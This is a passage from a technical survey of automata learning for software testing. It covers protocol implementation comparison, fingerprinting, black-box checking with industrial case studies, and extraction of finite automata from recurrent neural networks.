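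QUIC is a newer protocol that combines the jobs of TCP and TLS. Its specification runs to about 80,000 words, and turning it into a formal reference model would be a lot of work. Ang, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations*, avoided this by comparing implementations. They learned 186 models of 19 servers under up to five security configurations. Some input symbols also specified how long to wait before sending a message. A difference between two models meant that at least one server might be wrong, so they checked it against the specification. They found 55 errors, five of which were listed in the public register of vulnerabilities, and an ambiguity in the specification that could let attackers take servers offline. Such a comparison can't find a mistake that all the servers share.

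Bäumer and colleagues list two studies that used similar methods on mobile networks. In a 2024 study, Tu and colleagues learned 19 models of the 5G software in phone modems, using 29 symbols, and used the models of some modems to look for counterexamples in others. In a 2025 study, Dong and colleagues learned four models of the core networks behind the antennas and used them to generate further tests.

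### Identifying an unknown implementation

If every implementation has a different state machine, a tester can use the differences to identify the software a device is running, which is called *fingerprinting*. For example, it helps an owner find out whether a pair of headphones contains a Bluetooth chip with a known vulnerability. The tester needs a collection of learned models and a set of input sequences that distinguishes every pair of models. Running these sequences on the device rules out all the models but one.

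Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, learned models of more than 200 versions of two major TLS libraries to fingerprint them. A later study reused data from this work, in which 596 implementations share only 22 different models, some with 99 duplicates. A match can therefore narrow the choice to a group of versions without identifying the exact one. Two versions with the same model could still differ in a flaw that the model doesn't represent, such as an error in parsing message contents.

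In the later study, *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World*, Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the device's model is missing from the collection. Suppose the collection contains models of two simplified TLS servers, A and B. If a client sends `hello` twice, A answers both times but B reports an error at the second `hello`, so this sequence is enough to tell them apart. Now we test a third server, C, which also reports an error at the second `hello` but differs from B on the longer sequence `hello`, `kex` (key exchange), `hello`, `hello`. The fingerprint identifies C as B, and nothing in the result suggests a mistake.

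With real models, an implementation whose own model is missing is nearly always matched to another one. Kruger and colleagues removed one of the 22 TLS models at random and ran the fingerprints on all 596 implementations. On average, 4.5% were matched to the wrong model and none were reported as unknown. With 11 models missing, 45.9% of the matches were wrong and only 2.2% of the implementations matched nothing.

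The obvious alternative is to learn every device from scratch. But with light testing, L# produced a wrong model for 75.9% of the implementations, using about 2.6 million inputs and resets. With more thorough testing, it used 14.3 million and was still wrong for 32.6%. (The researchers treated the 22 models as the truth, so "wrong" means different from those.)

Their own algorithm, INFERNAL, combines the two approaches:

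1. It runs a fingerprint to find the most likely match among the known models.
2. It treats the match as a hypothesis and looks for a counterexample with randomised Wp tests.
3. If there is no match, or a test fails, it learns a new model. It uses the known models as a guide by testing whether the new device has states like theirs.
4. It adds the new model to the collection and moves on to the next device.

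The combined approach saves the most work when many devices share a few models. With a perfect teacher and $N$ devices that have $r$ different models of at most $n$ states each, repeated use of L# needs at most $Nn$ equivalence queries, while the combined approach with L# as its learner needs at most $rn + N$. For the TLS collection, with $N = 596$, $r = 22$ and $n = 14$, these limits are 8,344 and 904.

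Without a perfect teacher, INFERNAL can also make mistakes. It made none when it started with 21 of the 22 TLS models. With 11, it assigned the wrong model to 0.7% of the implementations, compared with 32.9% when learning from scratch, and used 3.5 million inputs and resets instead of 14.2 million. Results for SSH, Bluetooth and the messaging protocol MQTT varied a lot, and depended more on the test method than on the learner or fingerprint. Using the complete Wp-method for two extra states almost eliminated the errors but took many more interactions.

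Kruger and colleagues warn that a false match can make a vulnerable device look safe. Since the true model is unknown in practice, they suggest learning models of a few of the devices several times with different random tests, and doubling the number of tests until all the runs produce the same model. This is sensible, but all the runs could still miss the same rare behaviour, such as the printer controller's response to one input repeated eight times.

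### Checking a suspicious path

A learned model may contain a path that the system doesn't have, because a wrong hypothesis can merge two different states. But a suspicious path is a sequence of inputs with predicted outputs, so anyone can test it by running the inputs on the system. If the outputs match, the system does behave that way, even if the rest of the model is wrong.

For every SSH server that seemed to break the rule, Bäumer and colleagues took one forbidden sequence from the server's model and ran it with their own SSH program, outside the learner. They counted a violation as confirmed only if the server completed the handshake and went on to the login stage. For two servers, and for one type of key exchange on a third, learning hadn't finished after an hour, so they stopped it and used the latest hypothesis. All three servers had real violations. One of them was Tectia SSH, the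 other server with a severe vulnerability, which could leave a user logged in to an attacker's account without the user noticing.

Maehren and colleagues built this check into the learning loop. When their program found a suspicious path in a hypothesis, the tester immediately ran it on the server. If the server behaved differently from the hypothesis, the suspicion was wrong, but the learner used the sequence as a counterexample to correct the model.

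Replaying a path confirms only what the system does, and someone still has to decide whether it matters. On 43 of the domains, the server tolerated application data during the handshake. This looked alarming, but manual tests suggested that the servers simply discarded the data. The researchers couldn't be certain without seeing the code. The mapper can also cause false alarms. A bug in the researchers' message library put a wrong value in one message after the server had asked for a retry, and the servers of 87 domains checked that value. Running the same sequence through the same mapper would reproduce the error, so it helps to repeat the test with a separate program.

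A model with no suspicious paths is much weaker evidence, because it provides no sequence to replay. An engineer can check that a particular flaw is gone by running the old sequence on the new version, as de Ruiter and Poll did for Java. Checking that there are no flaws at all would require a complete test, which black-box methods can't provide. Light testing gets three out of four TLS models wrong, so a model without suspicious paths may be missing the faulty states.

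The alphabet also limits the result. The SSH models of 2017 passed their security checks, but they contained none of the optional messages that the Terrapin attack relies on. De Ruiter and Poll say their method would not have found a deliberate back door that opens when the same message arrives 100 times. It would also have missed Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read the server's memory. Their alphabet included a heartbeat request, but the harness sent only well-formed ones, and exploiting Heartbleed required a request that gave a false length for its contents.

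## Learning-based testing and comparison of software versions

In most of the protocol studies, researchers learned each model as completely as they could and then looked for faults. In *learning-based testing*, an engineer specifies in advance what the software must never do and can start looking for faults much sooner, before the model is complete. Even a small, unfinished model may predict a forbidden run, and the engineer can check the prediction by sending the same inputs to the system. Because the purpose is to find faults, the model can stay wrong about behavior unrelated to them.

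### Black-box checking

Peled and colleagues proposed the basic procedure in 1999 and called it black-box checking. They intended it for acceptance tests by users who can't see a product's design, and for large systems in which only one feature matters, such as call waiting in a telephone switch. They considered it wasteful to learn the whole system before running a model checker on the result. For example, if the requirement is that a certain error message never appears, testers needn't finish the model before looking for the message.

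The procedure begins like any other learning run, with membership queries that lead to a hypothesis. It then continues as follows:

1. A model checker searches the hypothesis for an input sequence whose predicted outputs violate the requirement.
2. If it finds one, the tester runs the sequence on the system.
3. If the system gives the predicted outputs, the violation is real and the tester reports a fault.
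4. If the outputs differ from the prediction, the sequence is a counterexample. The learner uses it to refine the hypothesis, and the procedure returns to step 1.
5. If the model checker finds no violation, a conformance tester compares the hypothesis with the system. A counterexample again goes to the learner. If there is none, the procedure ends without having found a fault.

The three-state counter can show both outcomes of a replay. Suppose it has to meet two requirements:

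- An *a* directly after two *b*s must produce C.
- The output A must never come directly after the output C.

For *bba*, the learner's one-state first hypothesis predicts BBA, which violates the requirement about two *b*s. The tester runs *bba* on the real counter and gets BBC, so the counter behaves properly and the hypothesis is wrong. L* uses this counterexample to build the correct three-state model, as it did in the first section. This time the model checker found the counterexample by computation, without a conformance test, and a single run of the system confirmed it.

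The new hypothesis always produces C after two *b*s, but for *bbaa* it predicts BBCA, in which A comes directly after C. The real counter also gives BBCA, so it breaks the other requirement, and the tester can report the fault with a repeatable four-input test. Vaandrager points out that such a result may also mean that the requirement is wrong, so somebody still has to decide whether to change the counter or the requirement.

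Adding a *runtime monitor*, which compares the outputs of every query with the requirements, whatever the query's purpose, makes the procedure faster. If the requirements forbade the counter to output C, the monitor would report a fault as soon as any test included *bba*. Without the monitor, the procedure would treat *bba* as a counterexample, build a new hypothesis, find the violation in it and run the sequence again before reporting the fault.

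### How much work it saves

Finding a fault can take far less work than establishing that there is none. Let $p$ be the number of inputs, $l$ the actual number of states in the system, and $n$ the largest number the tester considers possible. Peled and colleagues show that if there is a fault, the exponential part of the running time is $p^l$. If there is none, the tester must also rule out hidden combination locks up to the assumed size, which adds a term with the factor $p^{n-l+1}$. For a system with ten inputs and five states, and a limit of 20 states, $p^l$ is 100,000 and $p^{n-l+1}$ is $10^{16}$.

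Despite this analysis, most later studies used a model checker only on the final model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues measured the disadvantage of this in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026). They simulated 77 models of real protocol software and industrial controllers, which together violated 310 requirements, and ran each experiment 50 times with different random tests.

The two approaches can be compared directly on the 118 violations for which the learner could also learn the complete model. Black-box checking, which checks every hypothesis, took an average of 4,047 queries to find a violation, while learning the full model before checking it took an average of 251,733. In the worst case, black-box checking needed 53% as many queries.

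Over all 50 runs, black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations, and an average run found 278. The hypotheses averaged 17 states at that point, compared with 210 for the complete systems. The largest controller has 3,966 states, but hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 requirements.

The saving almost disappears when there is no violation to find. On 43 systems that met at least one of their requirements, the complete procedure and ordinary learning each took about 121,000 queries on average. Both figures exclude the last round of conformance testing, as is usual in such experiments.

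Pellen and colleagues also tried tests generated from the requirements alone, without learning. These tests found 32 of 48 violations, although the tester could run ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed. Those 32 violations took an average of 127,137 inputs each to find, compared with 1,212 for black-box checking. Black-box checking found all 48, as expected, because the researchers had selected violations that it could find with low or moderate effort. The difference in the number of inputs is more informative. It may arise because a requirement can specify how a server must answer a certain message without mentioning the login that has to come first. A learner discovers such steps as it explores and records them in its hypothesis.

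These results may not carry over to requirements that engineers write themselves. A program generated the requirements for the industrial controllers, which account for 182 of the 310 violations, and the protocol requirements came from published standards. The simulated systems are also learned models, so they lack any faults that earlier learners missed.

### Brakes, banks and trucks

Karl Meinke and his colleagues at KTH, a university in Stockholm, built a tool called LBTest around the same loop. It combines a learner, the existing model checker NuSMV and a tester that looks for counterexamples at random. The user writes requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds expressions such as "always", "eventually", "in the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. LBTest reports a failure if the system violates a requirement in the way the model predicts, and a pass for that test if it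 doesn't.

*Learning-Based Testing* (Meinke, 2015) describes a trial with Volvo on a brake-by-wire system, which connects the brake pedal to the brakes electronically. A central controller calculates how much braking force to request, and a control unit at each of the four wheels keeps that wheel from locking. The system has 25 continuous variables, such as speeds and torques. LBTest needs a finite model, so its mapper allowed only three inputs: accelerator fully down, brake fully down, or neither. The tests therefore never included a half-pressed brake pedal. The mapper also grouped the outputs, for example by counting the car as moving above 10 km/h and a wheel as slipping above a slip rate of 0.2.

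Volvo supplied 14 requirements, and the researchers could express nine of them in temporal logic. One says that if the driver brakes at more than 10 km/h and the front right wheel is slipping, the braking torque at that wheel must be zero. As a formula, it has this form:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{brake} \wedge \mathit{moving} \wedge \mathit{slip} \rightarrow \mathit{torque} = 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". In Meinke's version, the names of the slip and torque variables seem to refer to the rear right wheel instead. This may be an error only in the presentation, but if the tool used the same formula, a pass would provide no evidence about the front wheel, because a tester can detect violations only of the formula it is given.

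LBTest built its third hypothesis within 400 milliseconds. Meinke reports that the tool found errors in the brake system and in both of the other industrial systems in the same series:

- One was a finance application with 619,000 lines of code, including the libraries it depends on, and more than 100 databases, which made resets expensive. For one requirement, the researchers ran two seven-hour sessions. Both ended in a pass after about 86,000 runs of the software, with hypotheses of up to 503 states.
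- The other was part of an online shopping platform that its owners had developed and tested over 12 years. The researchers wrote 11 requirements for it, and LBTest reported violations of two. One was a real fault, concerning a rule that the program must eventually carry out every scheduled job. The other was a mistake in the requirement, which used the wrong version of "until". The ordinary version demands that the awaited event really happens, while the weaker one also allows for it never happening.

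Learning requires many runs, which is a problem if the software normally runs only on special hardware. Truck makers test control units on rigs that reproduce the vehicle's electronics, and these rigs are scarce. *Virtualised Embedded Systems for Testing and Development (VIRTUES)* (Meinke and Rasmusson, 2017) describes a three-and-a-half-year project that replaced the hardware with an emulator. The emulator ran the same compiled program as the control unit in a Scania truck. LBTest controlled it through a debugger, so the program needed no extra test code. Since an emulator is software, a company can run many copies at once. The project team estimated that 90% of the work done on the rigs could move to such a platform if somebody developed it into a product.

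### Other kinds of model

State machines suit software that responds to a sequence of inputs, but many programs simply calculate a result. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, reviewed 52 papers on learning-based testing and found the same loop with several other kinds of model:

| Model | Typical system | How the tool chooses the next test |
|---|---|---|
| State machine | protocols, controllers, phone apps | a model checker or a conformance tester |
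| Polynomials | numerical functions | an algebraic method solves for inputs that violate a requirement |
| Decision tree | numerical functions, machine learning models | a logic solver finds inputs for each branch, or inputs that violate a requirement |
| Several models from simulated evolution | numerical functions | it looks for inputs on which the models disagree |

Some of the papers apply the loop to recurrent neural networks, which the next section covers. Learning can improve testing even without a model checker. In a study of the Linux TCP software, learning-based tests that did not use one did better than tests without learning.

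Rahman and Eisty describe most of the approaches as theoretical or confined to experiments. The case studies met some of the same obstacles as protocol researchers. A study of message brokers found 17 bugs, but varying answers and long running times complicated the work, and people had to analyse the results by hand.

Requirements cause a further difficulty. In a 2016 assessment of LBTest on vehicle control units, 23% of the requirements could not be made suitable for black-box testing. Most of the others had to be rewritten because they contradicted one another or left out assumptions about the inputs. LBTest then found eight of the ten errors that the researchers had inserted. Users of this method should therefore expect to spend a good deal of time on the requirements before learning begins.

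### Replacing an old program

When a company replaces an old program, it often has no written requirements. The old program shows what the new one should do, but perhaps nobody fully understands it. Philips faced this problem with the software that starts up and shuts down the computers in one of its X-ray systems for guiding medical procedures. Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager (2016) describe the project in *Refactoring of Legacy Software using Model Learning and Equivalence Checking*.

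The old program tracked its state with flags scattered across the code. A new hardware component required a new version, which the developers wrote as an explicit state machine. Some devices would keep the old hardware, so both versions had to behave identically from outside. The two versions and their shared code totaled 3,365 lines of C++. The developers knew their unit tests were far from complete.

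The researchers learned a model of each program with LearnLib. They then ran an *equivalence checker*, which either establishes that two known state machines behave identically or returns an input sequence on which they differ. When it returned one, they ran the sequence on both programs:

- If a program's outputs differed from those of its own model, the model was wrong. The learner used the sequence as a counterexample.
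- If both programs did what their models predicted, the programs really were different. The developers then had to decide which behaviour they wanted, and could change either program.

A comparison of two incomplete models is therefore useful whichever way it turns out, since every difference reveals either an error in a model or a difference between the programs. These were the rounds of comparison:

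| Inputs | Old program | New program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 states, 9 hours | 3 states, 20 minutes | fault in the new program |
| 9 | same model | 7 states, 2.3 hours | fault in the old program |
| 9 | 7 states, 1.2 hours | same model | models equivalent |
| 12 | 9 states, 2.8 hours | 9 states, 3.5 hours | models equivalent |

The new program at first handled switching the system off and two kinds of service command in the same way, which the unit tests had missed. After the developers fixed this, the equivalence checker found a sequence of five inputs that ended with a press of the off button. The old program ignored the button because an earlier command had set a flag indicating that the program was stopping, and nothing had cleared it. With nine inputs there are 59,049 sequences of length five, and trying them all at about ten seconds each would have taken almost a week.

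The comparison revealed the old program's fault only because the new program didn't share it. If the developers had copied the faulty logic, the models would have matched. The method also couldn't detect timing differences, because the adapter waited about ten seconds after each input before reading the outputs.

This wait is also why such small models took hours to learn. Smeenk and colleagues learned the 3,410-state printer controller with about 60 million sequences in under nine hours, since each took only half a millisecond. At the speed of the Philips software, the same number of sequences would take 19 years. Schuts and colleagues could not shorten the wait, because the program controlled Windows services whose response times varied. They suggest running several copies in parallel, which in an earlier experiment made learning 1.83 times faster each time the number of copies doubled.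 Replacing their version of L* with TTT cut the number of inputs to about a third.

A later version of a program usually resembles the one before it, so the learner can start from the earlier version's model. Peled, Yannakakis and Alex Groce studied this case in 2006. They started from a model that had become inaccurate, for example because the system had recently changed, and used the results of model checking to help the learner update it.

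Comparison also works with more than two programs. Rahman and Eisty mention a study of 27 implementations of the same to-do list application, in which learned models revealed seven that behaved differently from the rest.

### Why faults are certain and proofs are not

As with the suspicious paths in protocol models, once a tester has reproduced a violation on the system, the result depends only on the requirement and the mapper, not on how good the model was.

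This applies to *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the rule that the shopping platform must carry out every scheduled job. No finite run can violate such a rule, because the job might still start later. But a model can predict a loop that the system could repeat forever without starting the job. Peled and colleagues consider a tester who sends the inputs of this loop $r$ times. If the system follows the prediction every time, either the violation is real or the system has more than $r$ states. A system with $r$ states or fewer must have ended some repetition in a state in which it had started that repetition or an earlier one, so it could go on in the same way forever. LBTest may give only a warning in such cases, and Pellen and colleagues limited their study to safety properties.

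A proof that the *model* meets a requirement is much less reliable when applied to the system. Suppose that whenever the counter outputs C and the next two inputs are *b* and *a*, the *a* must produce another C. A model checker can prove this for the three-state model, because after C the count is 1, *b* raises it to 2, and *a* then produces C. But the real system might be the faulty four-state counter from the section on complete test suites, which passes all eight tests for $k = 0$. For *bbbaba* it outputs BBBCBA, which breaks the requirement even though the proof about the model is correct.

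So the proof applies to the system only to the extent that the equivalence check shows the model is correct. If the system passes a $k$-complete test suite, it either meets the requirement or has more than $n + k$ states, where $n$ is the number of states in the model. If the check uses random sampling, it shows only that violations are probably rare among inputs drawn in the same way. In the Philips project, this limitation applies to both models. The equivalence checker proved that the final models were identical, but that result extends to the programs only if both models are correct.

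Rahman and Eisty go further and treat it as a sign of adequate testing when the model checker finds no more violations. The counter shows why this is too optimistic. If its only requirement had been that A never follows C, the one-state hypothesis would have satisfied it, because that hypothesis never outputs C. A tester who stopped there would have approved a system that breaks the requirement after four inputs.

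## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

In most respects, a trained recurrent network is easier to learn than a chip or a server. The learner can reliably reset it by restoring the initial hidden state, no packets get lost, and the network's own symbols can serve as the input alphabet, so nobody has to write a mapper. Only the equivalence query is just as hard. Researchers have answered it by comparing the hypothesis with groups of hidden states, by sampling at random, by starting from a requirement, and by running conformance tests designed for software.

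As far as they knew, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav were the first to use a trained recurrent network as the teacher in Angluin's setting (*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2018). They had an advantage over testers of bank cards because they could read the network's hidden state after every symbol.

### Grouping hidden states

Older methods also read the hidden states but didn't use a learner. In 1996 Omlin and Giles found that the hidden states of their networks tended to lie in small clusters. They divided the range of each number in the hidden state into $q$ equal intervals. This split the space of hidden states into regions, and they treated each region as one state of a DFA. To find the transitions, their program started from the initial hidden state, fed the network each symbol in turn and noted which region the new hidden state fell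 into. It continued only from regions it had not seen before, so a single hidden state represented its whole region.

A hidden state of $d$ numbers gives $q^d$ regions. For $q = 2$, the eight numbers in Omlin and Giles's networks give 256 regions, and 50 numbers would give about $10^{15}$. Later researchers grouped the hidden states with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ clusters by distance, but they had to choose $k$ in advance. Both methods fix the regions before extraction begins, and neither detects when a region is too coarse. Kolen had already objected in 1994 that two nearby hidden states can move apart exponentially as the network reads more input, so the states in one region need not behave alike.

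### Checking a hypothesis against the regions

Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. At any time they have two models of the network: the hypothesis from L* and the automaton formed by the regions. If both are right, they must agree with each other. A disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and a run of the network shows which. An equivalence query works like this:

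1. The program starts in the network's initial hidden state and the hypothesis's initial state, and follows both in parallel. It records which state of the hypothesis goes with each region.
2. If the network accepts a sequence that the hypothesis rejects, or the other way round, the sequence is a counterexample and goes to the learner.
3. Two sequences $w_1$ and $w_2$ may lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some continuation $s$ then separates those two states, so the hypothesis accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other. According to the regions, both should get the same answer. The program runs both on the network.
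4. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either sequence, the learner gets a counterexample. If the hypothesis was right about both, the region is too coarse. The program splits it and explores again.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the program accepts the hypothesis.

Suppose a network accepts sequences with an even number of 1s, and the learner's hypothesis is the correct two-state automaton. With only one region, the empty sequence and the sequence *1* lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. The empty continuation separates these states, since the hypothesis accepts the first sequence and rejects the second. The network also accepts the first and rejects the second, so the program keeps the hypothesis and splits the region.

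Weiss and colleagues train a support vector machine for each split. This is a standard classifier that puts the boundary between two groups as far from both as possible. Each split normally adds one region, however many numbers the hidden state has.

Every counterexample comes from a run of the network, so each state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, as with software. Accepting a hypothesis is much weaker evidence about the network, because the hypothesis and the regions can agree while both are wrong. Weiss and colleagues state that this agreement does not guarantee equivalence with the network.

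The risk is greatest at the start, when there is only one region and the hypothesis is so small that the two can easily agree. The researchers therefore gave the program an accepted and a rejected sequence, or some short random ones, to try as counterexamples. They also made the first split much more aggressive, cutting the space along ten dimensions at once into as many as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ regions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* reports tests with both precautions removed. In 17 of 18 settings, extraction then finished in under a second on average and produced automata of about two states, which agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of the sequences.

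The aggressive first split also seems to create most of the final regions. In a series of runs on poorly trained networks, the final number of regions averaged between 1,029 and 1,035. If the first split produced all 1,024, the careful refinement that follows added only five to eleven on average.

### Errors in networks with perfect scores

For the longer account, Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 randomly generated DFAs with five or ten states. Half the networks were LSTMs and half GRUs, two common designs of recurrent network. They stopped each extraction after 30 seconds and used the last hypothesis. In every setting where the networks reached 100% test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with them on every sampled sequence, including those of 1,000 symbols.

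They ran the older methods on the same networks. These are averages for ten LSTMs with a hidden size of 100, trained on ten-state DFAs with three symbols:

| Method | Time | States | Agreement with the network on sequences of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with refined regions | 21 seconds | 23 | 99% |
| Two intervals per dimension | 501 seconds | 83,402 | 100%, but the automaton covered only 2% of the sequences |
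| k-means | 63 seconds | 12 | 74% |

On GRUs trained on five-state DFAs, k-means did about as well as the new method.

The most striking results came from networks that looked perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained one to recognise simple e-mail addresses, which had to begin with a letter, contain an @ sign and end in .com, .net or a form such as .co.uk. It made no errors on 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`. In 400 seconds, random search found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied. However, the method did not produce a usable surrogate: the automaton it produced after about three minutes had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set.

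Another network had to accept sequences containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. It also scored perfectly on 20,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. After 9.5 seconds, the learner produced exactly the right automaton. The program kept searching and 85 seconds later found that the network wrongly accepted `aca11`, which contains no digit except 1. By the 400-second time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states.

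If the search had stopped after a minute, the usual evaluation would have missed the error. The network classified all 22,000 sequences in the two sets correctly, so the automaton for the intended language would have scored 100% as a surrogate, even though it disagrees with the network on `aca11`.

Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced brackets among the letters a to z. No DFA can accept this language exactly, because brackets can be nested to any depth and a DFA can count only so far. The learner therefore proposed a series of automata, most of which handled one more level of nesting than the one before. These are the results after 400 seconds:

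| Network | Search | Counterexamples | Deepest nesting learned | Agreement on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | refined regions | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | refined regions | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

Only about one in 22,000 random sequences of seven symbols has balanced brackets nested at least two deep, and deeper nesting is even rarer. The region-based search found each counterexample in at most 14 seconds. The ninth counterexample it found for the GRU was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training sequences.

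Extraction became slow when a network had learned its language badly. For LSTMs with a hidden size of 50 and a test accuracy of about 74%, increasing the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds enlarged the automata from 116 to 810 states on average, but raised their agreement with the networks only from about 85% to 90%. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Most of the time went into filling the learner's table, whereas with protocols and controllers, testing usually takes most of the effort. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with TTT.

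### Random sampling

In 2018, Mayr and Yovine proposed the simpler answer of using Angluin's random tests, with the number of samples and the guarantee described in the section on random sampling. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any network design. L* may never finish if the network's language isn't regular, so they limited the number of states and the length of the queries, as Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

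Sampling does well on easy languages. With up to 1,000 samples per query, Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven languages of the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark, in about ten seconds each. Their own method took less than a second, but for three of the seven languages its first counterexample came from the random samples they had added as a precaution.

For rare behaviour, such as nested brackets, the distribution from which test sequences are drawn matters more than their number. One option is to draw them from the network's own predictions. This is possible with a network trained as a *language model*, which assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including an end marker. Weiss and colleagues could do this because they used such a network. They turned it into a classifier by accepting a sequence only if every symbol in it, and the end marker, had at least a chosen probability.

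On a GRU trained on sequences with three kinds of brackets, sampling produced a counterexample in under a second, but it had 57 symbols, and the learner spent the rest of the 400 seconds processing it. With samples limited to ten symbols, the learner went through 23 automata, and the last one accepted `]]]}`, which the network correctly rejects. The region-based search found short counterexamples for the same network, and the resulting automaton led the researchers to a real error in the network, which accepted `[([a]])`.

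### Starting from a requirement

Khmelnitsky and colleagues adapted black-box checking to networks. The user supplies a DFA $A$ that accepts every sequence the network is allowed to accept. For a network that recognises XML documents, for example, $A$ might require a closing tag somewhere after every opening tag. The method then checks whether the network $R$ accepts any sequence that $A$ rejects. The requirement is $L(R) \subseteq L(A)$, where $L(R)$ and $L(A)$ are the sets of sequences that $R$ and $A$ accept.

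As with software, a model checker looks for violations in the hypothesis $H$, and the program tries them on the network $R$. If $H$ meets the requirement $A$, the program draws random sequences and looks for any that $R$ accepts and $H$ rejects. It can ignore sequences that $H$ accepts and $R$ rejects, however many there are, because $L(R) \subseteq L(H)$ and $L(H) \subseteq L(A)$ together imply $L(R) \subseteq L(A)$. If the random check finds nothing, violations are probably rare under the sampling distribution.

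The researchers trained LSTMs on 30 random DFAs and wrote 138 requirements, each of which allowed everything in the training language and some sequences outside it. They compared their procedure with random sampling alone and with extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards:

| Method | Requirements found violated | Average time | Average length of the violating sequence | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
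| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during extraction was clearly better than checking afterwards, and it needed much smaller automata, with 26 states on average instead of 319.

The property-directed method's time advantage over random sampling is less convincing. At the chosen settings, sampling had to draw 16.6 million sequences before it could report that a requirement held, whereas the first random check in the property-directed method needed about 16,600. At the average speed of roughly 3,100 queries a second, the 16 sampling runs that found no violation would all have reached the ten-minute limit, and they alone would account for about 70 seconds of sampling's 92-second average. Sampling also found 13 more violations.

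The main strength of the property-directed method is that its results are easier to understand. In one case, the network wrongly accepted *abcee*. In the extracted automaton, *abce* formed a loop, which suggested that the network might also accept sequences with *abce* repeated. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested *abce* repeated 1 to 100 times and followed by *e*, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 sequences. They found such "faulty flows" in 81 of the 109 cases.

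They also tested seven networks that recognised chains of contact between people, which could help to trace infections. Two-state hypotheses were enough to find pairs of people whom a network wrongly treated as having met. Random sampling was about as fast, but the sequences it found averaged 13 people instead of two, which made the wrong contact harder to identify.

### Conformance tests from software

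In the thesis *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) again treats the network as a black box and builds the tests from the current hypothesis, as one would for a protocol implementation. In experiments published in 2022, Muškardin and co-workers in Graz used such tests, which were designed for software, to find counterexamples to models learned by other state-of-the-art extraction methods that were designed for networks.

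Balanced brackets show why tests built from the hypothesis can be effective. Suppose the hypothesis handles up to $d$ levels of nesting. The access sequence for its deepest state opens $d$ brackets, and a word that distinguishes this state from the one that rejects everything must close all $d$. Putting `()` between the two gives a balanced sequence with one more level. With 28 symbols, `()` is one of 784 possible middle parts of length two, whatever the value of $d$. A complete W-method suite for one extra state contains this test, so a tester that runs the whole suite is certain to try it. A tester that chooses every symbol at random has to open and close all the brackets by chance, which becomes less likely with every level.

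The choice of learner also matters when no DFA fits the network exactly. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) entered their method in TAYSIR, a competition in extracting simple models from neural networks, and compared L* with the tree-based learner of Kearns and Vazirani. L* explores more systematically, takes fewer rounds and depends less on the tester. The tree-based learner needs $n$ rounds to reach $n$ states, so a user can stop it early and keep a small approximation.

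### Later methods

Region-based methods have continued to develop. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep the idea of Weiss and colleagues but replace the support vector machine with a calculation. To separate two hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, they place a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A hidden state $x$ lies on the boundary if

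$$(h_2 - h_1) \cdot \left(x - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right) = 0,$$

and the sign of the left-hand side shows which side of the boundary any other hidden state is on. This requires no training. For the LSTM trained on the third Tomita grammar, extraction took 3.4 seconds instead of 8.1. For most languages, both versions ran until the ten-second limit.

The program also stops if it has made more than ten splits without finding a counterexample. That rule saves time, but it provides no evidence that the hypothesis is right.

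*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a form of passive learning, without equivalence queries. It builds a tree that stores a finite set of sequences and then merges the tree's states.

Other researchers have extracted richer models, because many networks output probabilities and some can count further than a small DFA. Weiss and colleagues adapted L* to learn probabilistic automata in 2019. In 2025 Wickramasinghe and colleagues combined a partition of the hidden states with linear algebra to extract weighted automata, which assign each sequence a number. When L* learns nested brackets, it produces an automaton in each round that handles deeper nesting than the last. Yellin and Weiss (2021) used the pattern in this series to infer a grammar that covers any depth.

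### Matching the network and matching the language

An extracted automaton can be judged by whether it matches the network, which is what a surrogate is for, or by whether it matches the language that the researchers trained the network on. Papers often report a match with the language as though it were a match with the network. Weiss and colleagues, for example, note that in 36 of the 54 extractions in their 2018 paper, the method accepted an automaton for exactly the training language. Such an automaton matches the network only if the network learned the language perfectly, and the user wants to find out whether it did.

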